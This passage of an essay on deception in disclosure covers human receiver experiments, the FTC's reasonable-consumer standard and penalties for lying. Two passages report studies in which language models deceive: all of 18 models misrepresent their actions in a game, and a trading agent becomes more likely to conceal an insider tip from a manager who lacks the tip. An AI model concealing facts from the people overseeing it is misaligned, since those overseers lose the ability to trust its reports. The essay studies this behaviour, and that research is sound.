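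The main reason was that when two pairs had one source in common, people ignored it and compared the other two sources in isolation. This is like a buyer who already has a specification sheet choosing the longer of two reviews without noticing that it mostly repeats the sheet. Even the participants who made perfect guesses with every pair largely used this shortcut. Whether facts come in one document or two makes no difference to an ideal receiver, but it mattered to these participants, even though each source was simple and nobody was trying to mislead them.

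### Language models as receivers

Language models increasingly read product pages and reports on people's behalf, so the same questions apply to them. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, Cherep and colleagues studied how model agents respond to choice architecture, the way options are arranged and described. In a well-known example with people, automatic enrolment in US retirement plans raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%. Frey and Ethayarajh report that recent experiments, including those by Cherep and colleagues, suggest that model agents are more susceptible than people to choice architecture designed for people.

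On this evidence, models, like people, are sensitive to presentation, and may be more so. But this sensitivity doesn't necessarily make them easy to deceive. A default option can change what an agent does without changing what it believes about the options, which isn't deception under Sobel's test. To detect deception, an experimenter would have to ask the agent about the facts as well as record its choice.

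Current models can easily add up 20 small whole numbers, whereas two-thirds of the people who took the test got at least one table wrong. The addition game is therefore a poor test of whether a model is suspicious, because a model that adds correctly learns the secret number without having to consider why the sender chose a long report. The silence game is a better test because a model can't calculate a number that the sender has withheld.

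Experiments with models as senders can't answer the question either. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested 18 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and models from the Claude 3 and Gemma 3 families. All of them are now well behind the best models. Each model chose an action in a simple game and then sent the other player a message about it. Every model misrepresented its action in at least some conditions. Models did this more often when it could benefit them, and those that reasoned better tended to do it more.

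Taylor and Bergen count a message as deceptive if it would serve the sender's goals when "a credulous, rational recipient" acts on it. This definition assumes the receiver's response, which the experiment does not measure. One of their games is matching pennies, in which one player wins what the other loses. An ideal receiver would ignore the message in that game, as the Germans do in the standard equilibrium of Crawford's D-Day game.

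The human results suggest that a model that misleads selectively as a sender may still not be suspicious enough as a receiver. Participants in the addition game took both roles. As a group, they sent long reports to hide low numbers, yet still guessed too high when they received long reports themselves. Neither Cherep and colleagues' results nor Taylor and Bergen's show whether current models treat silence as bad news.

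### Stakes, repetition and help from software

People make mistakes even when the stakes are large, though they might take more care over a mortgage than over the small sums in these experiments. *Complex Disclosure* cites a 2017 study by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor of 23,894 employees at a US firm, who chose among health plans that differed only in premiums and in how they shared costs. Most chose a plan that was worse than another on offer, and overspent by the equivalent of 24% of their premiums. The calculations were harder than adding up 20 numbers, so higher stakes may come with harder problems.

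Feedback taught people to distrust silence, but obfuscation was still profitable after 30 rounds of feedback on long reports. With medium and long reports, the gap between receivers' earnings and the best they could have achieved by judging from length alone did fall, from about 18% to about 13%. Senders also learned, using longer reports for low numbers as the game went on. Someone who buys a house or an insurance policy gets far less feedback and rarely acts as the seller. The experiments may therefore overstate how well people handle disclosure in ordinary markets.

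Real sellers also tend to disclose some facts and omit others. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* studies senders with several attributes to report. The receiver then has to work out what a missing attribute implies and why the sender chose to reveal the others.

Participants in the addition game had no calculators. With one, they could have added up every report correctly, and senders would have gained nothing from making reports longer. The researchers suggest selling receivers a calculator, and expect overconfident people to undervalue it because someone who is sure of a total sees little reason to pay to check it.

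Software that combines sources could also help, as Guan's results suggest, but only with information the sender has provided. When the sender withholds information, the receiver still has to think about the sender's motives or rely on an agent that does. If the agent is a language model that responds strongly to presentation, a seller may find it easier to influence the agent than the person using it.

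## Whose picture of the receiver decides the verdict

The same small print can inform a careful reader and mislead one who skims. To reach a single verdict on a message, we have to decide whose beliefs count: those the sender expects to produce, those the actual receiver forms, or those a reasonable person would form.

### Three possible receivers

Sobel uses the beliefs that the sender expects to produce. This fits the ordinary idea that deception is deliberate, but it means a sender who overestimates the audience can mislead people without counting as deceptive. The definition for structural causal games and the functional definition in *AI Deception* use the actual receiver's beliefs. Under both, a message that fools nobody is not deceptive, even if the sender meant to fool someone.

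The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, takes a reasonable person as the receiver. Under its policy statement on deception, FTC (1983), a company deceives if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and to affect the consumer's choices. The FTC does not have to find anyone who was actually misled.

Two examples show how these choices can conflict. Suppose a gym advertises "$10 a month" in a large headline and adds in small print that the price rises to $40 after three months. The owner honestly expects customers to read both. Suppose also that a baker in Ohio sells "Danish pastry" and has never met anyone who took the name to mean that it came from Denmark. The pastry example comes from a 1963 case quoted in the policy statement. The table applies Sobel's comparison with other messages to each receiver's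 beliefs. For that comparison, the alternatives are that the gym puts both prices in the headline and the baker adds "made in Ohio".

| Message and customer | Receiver the sender expects | Actual receiver | Reasonable receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym advertisement, customer reads only the headline | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Gym advertisement, customer reads everything | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
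| "Danish pastry", customer thinks it is imported | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive |

Each receiver differs from the other two in one row. The last column follows the FTC's view that reasonable consumers may glance only at a headline, and that a company is not responsible for every outlandish misunderstanding.

Sobel points out that a "reasonable" receiver could be credulous, fully rational or some mixture. The FTC's reasonable consumer is a mixture. They discount obvious boasts, which takes some thought about the seller's motives, but often skip the fine print. How much they read depends on the situation. In one case, the FTC accepted that the text of an advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline, because people had to read the text to enter the contest it described.

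The standard is also partly empirical, since the FTC may use surveys, expert opinion or tests of the advertisement to find out how people interpret a claim. The FTC presumes an interpretation is reasonable if the company intended it. A baker who hoped customers would think the pastry was imported would therefore find it harder to rely on what the name usually means.

US law has not always assumed this receiver. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 24 Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, before 1983 a practice needed only a "capacity to deceive" to count as deceptive, and a court of appeals once said the law protects a public that includes "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". Critics of the 1983 standard said it would make deception harder to prove.

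Under the policy, if a company aims its message at weaker receivers, such as children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. In a case about toys, it adopted a finding that children are too young or inexperienced to suspect that a claim might be exaggerated, which means that they fail to reason about the sender's motives. The FTC also assumes that the audience knows more when an advertisement is aimed at doctors.

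### Audiences that read differently

A message to many people can inform most of them and mislead the rest. Suppose a heater model is unsafe, and each of its 100 owners initially gives this a probability of 1/2. The manufacturer can send one of two notices. Ninety owners understand the technical notice and move to 0.95, but ten misread it as reassurance and drop to 0.1. The plain notice is vaguer and moves all 100 owners to 0.8.

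| | Technical notice | Plain notice |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief in the truth | 0.865 | 0.8 |
| Average squared error | 0.083 | 0.04 |
| Owners left further from the truth than before | 10% | 0% |
| Belief of the worst-informed owners | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Under Sobel's test, the plain notice is deceptive if the test is applied to the average belief, because the technical notice would have produced a higher average. Comparing the notices by expected squared error favours the plain notice instead, because squaring gives more weight to the ten owners who are badly wrong. A rule that protects the worst-off group also favours the plain notice.

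Sobel notes that a message sent to several receivers may deceive only some of them. One could give a separate verdict for each group, but here either notice would deceive one of the groups. The technical notice deceives the ten owners who misread it, and the plain one deceives the other 90, who would have learned more from the technical one. Sobel's guarantee that a sender can always avoid deception therefore fails if the sender must not deceive anyone in a mixed audience.

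The FTC considers the share of consumers a practice misleads. Misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough, and the policy does not let a company offset them against the people it informed. But the share depends on how one defines the audience. If the ten owners who misread the notice are all among the 15 owners over 80, the notice misleads 10% of all owners but two-thirds of those over 80. The rule about targeted groups addresses this only if the manufacturer aimed the notice at that group.

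None of these rules takes account of what the owners do after reading the notice. If owners stop using the heater once they think it is more likely than not to be unsafe, the plain notice protects all 100 and the technical one protects 90. If they stop only once they think the probability that it is unsafe is at least 0.9, the technical notice still protects 90 but the plain one protects nobody.

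Sometimes the manufacturer can avoid the choice by sending both notices. If the ten would follow the plain one and the others the technical one, the average belief would be 0.935 and nobody's belief would be below 0.8. Either notice alone would then be deceptive by the averaged version of Sobel's test.

### What the sender knows about the receiver's limits

Suppose now that the owners are all alike, and the manufacturer doesn't know whether they can follow the technical notice. If it gives probability q to their misreading it, it expects their belief in the truth to be

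0.95(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.95 − 0.85q.

This is below the plain notice's 0.8 when q is above about 0.18. By Sobel's test, a manufacturer deceives the owners with the technical notice if it knows they will misread it, but not if it has no idea they might struggle, even if they all misread it.

The difficult case is a manufacturer that puts q at 0.1 and chooses not to run a cheap survey that could settle the question. Under Sobel's test, the technical notice isn't deceptive. Sending it would become deceptive if the survey showed that owners misread it, so the manufacturer has a reason not to run the survey.

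None of the definitions discussed so far covers this sender, but one could extend Sobel's comparison from messages to plans. Surveying the owners and then sending whichever notice suits them would give an expected belief of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.935. Sending the technical notice without a survey gives 0.865, so skipping the survey would count as deceptive. Without some limit on the effort required, this extension would classify every sender who does less than the maximum amount of research as deceptive.

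The FTC has a rule of this kind, though for a different purpose. If a seller "knew, or should have known" that an ordinary consumer would need some omitted information, the FTC presumes that the information matters to consumers. Its test of whether a practice is likely to mislead does not require intent, so a company that misled people by accident can still have broken the law. Evidence of intent can make deception easier to establish.

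Under the causal-game definition, the verdict depends on why the manufacturer chose the technical notice. The manufacturer intended to mislead if it hoped that owners would misread the notice and keep using the heater, even if it thought this unlikely to work. If it chose the notice only because it was cheaper to write, it had no such intent.

One way to tell whether a sender exploits a receiver's limit is to change the limit and see whether the message changes. A manufacturer that sends the technical notice only to owners who can't follow it is probably doing so on purpose.

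Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a related test on two open-weight language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In the scenario, an automated trader called Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger and buys shares. A manager, Amy, later asks whether non-public information reached Alpha before the announcement. In one version Amy knows only what Alpha reports, and in the other she has already seen the tip. The answer does not affect the profits in either version. Before each model picked an answer, Shkolnikov measured the probability it gave to the concealing answer, as a share of the total for "yes" and "no".

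Amy's ignorance of the tip raised this share by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. The effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when "yes" was the honest answer, but 8 points in Gemma and 1 in Qwen when the question was reversed, as in "Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?"

The models' preferences therefore responded to the description of what Amy knew. It is less clear whether they did so because concealment could mislead her. The sentence describing an informed Amy also repeats the fact that Alpha heard about the merger early, and the repetition alone might make the honest answer more likely. A follow-up experiment varied Amy's records and whether she would read the report, but it did not establish that the model was responding to how far the report could change her beliefs. Shkolnikov also did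 not test limits on Amy's ability to understand a report. That would require offering the model a true but confusing answer and varying how well she could follow it.

### Whether a free choice of receiver permits any verdict

A critic could say that a definition with an adjustable receiver is no definition at all, because one can get any verdict by choosing a suitable receiver. Under Sobel's definition, one can get either verdict on a single message this way, if there are at least two possible states and the sender had an alternative message. The message is deceptive if we assume that the receiver would be certain of a falsehood after it and certain of the truth after the alternative, but not if we assume that the receiver would believe the same thing after both.

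But whoever picks the receiver has to use the same one for every message. At least one available message is never deceptive, so an accuser can't use that receiver to condemn everything the sender might have said. If the receiver never reaches a warning on page 300, the accuser can't also complain about a false reassurance on page 299.

This rules out inconsistent accusations but leaves many that are consistent and far-fetched. A better reply is that a receiver model is a claim about real people, so evidence can support or undermine it. The FTC once dismissed a complaint that a company's unmarked craft products misled buyers in Alaska into thinking that Alaskan natives had made them by hand, because nobody had shown that buyers assumed this.

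Evidence about how readers interpret a message is less useful if the definition uses the receiver as the sender imagines them. A survey can show how customers read an advertisement, but not how the gym's owner expected them to read it. To establish that, an investigator would have to rely on internal documents, or on how the sender's messages vary with the audience. The objection is therefore most damaging to Sobel's own choice of receiver.

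It also helps to check whether the verdict stays the same for different receivers. By Sobel's test, the 50-item report about a bad product deceives a buyer who infers nothing from its length and reads anywhere from one to 49 items, so the accuser doesn't need to know exactly how many items the buyer reads.

Always assuming an ideal receiver would remove the freedom to choose the receiver, but it would count every true statement that settles the matter as non-deceptive, however unreadable. A lender could state its charges as a page of equations without being judged deceptive. The FTC, by contrast, expects qualifying disclosures to be legible and understandable.

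Assuming an ideal receiver doesn't always favour the sender either. Half-honest Sally deceives an ideal Rayco when she falsely claims high ability, but she could not deceive a firm that ignores whatever applicants say. The adjustable receiver seems the lesser problem, because evidence about readers can narrow the choice of receiver but could not change a verdict that assumes an ideal one.

### Penalties for lying and for deception

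Bertomeu and Cheynel assume a fully rational receiver, which sets aside the problem of choosing one, and study how to penalize the sender. In one illustration, a job applicant knows something about her own ability, but her credentials also reflect luck. A literally true report matches the credentials. The lying penalty, with weight c, grows with the gap between the report and the credentials. The deception penalty, with weight e, grows with the gap between the employer's estimate of her ability and her own estimate. She also gains from a higher estimate by the employer.

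The figures below come from the model's formulas when her ability, her error in judging it and her luck each have a variance of 1. The employer's uncertainty is the variance of her ability given the report. It starts at 1 and can't fall below 0.5, which is her own uncertainty.

| Lying penalty c | Deception penalty e | Share of luck passed on in the report | Average exaggeration | Employer's remaining uncertainty |
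|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 10 | 35% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 10 | 89% | 0.04 | 0.63 |

With a deception penalty, an applicant with a lucky grade understates it, because a literally true report would give the employer too high an opinion of her. Reports become more informative, so the employer relies on them more, and applicants gain more by exaggerating. The average exaggeration doesn't mislead the employer, who expects it and subtracts it. A heavier lying penalty makes the applicant stick to her actual credentials, even when luck has improved them.

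Reports can therefore be nearly as informative as possible while being far from literally true. To achieve this with the smallest loss to the sender, Bertomeu and Cheynel would combine a very heavy penalty for deception with a moderate penalty for lying (0.5 in this example). If they also link the two penalties, so that an untrue report is penalized less when it misleads nobody, the sender's expected loss can fall almost to zero.

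All this assumes that the deception penalty can depend on what the applicant knew about her ability. Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider an authority that sees only her report and her credentials. It infers her ability from the two together and penalizes any gap between that inference and the employer's estimate. In the linear equilibria they study, this penalty has no effect. Even with e at 10, the results match the table's first row.

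Two applicants can have the same credentials even though one is lucky and the other able. The authority can't tell them apart, so they face the same penalties for any given report. They also gain equally from impressing the employer, so they send the same report. The report then depends only on the credentials, and the employer can infer the credentials from it. The authority sees the credentials directly, but this tells it nothing more, so its estimate always equals the employer's. It therefore finds no gap to penalize, even though the employer has overestimated the lucky applicant.

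An authority that wants to penalize deception as well as lying therefore needs evidence about the underlying facts, such as an audit, internal records or later events. Otherwise it can only enforce the literal meaning of the report.

If receivers are bounded, the authority also needs to know what they came to believe. It can calculate a rational employer's estimate, but to determine what people who skim believe, it would need surveys or a standard like the FTC's reasonable consumer. If it assumed a rational reader, it would charge the gym nothing for deception, because such a reader of the small print expects to pay $40.
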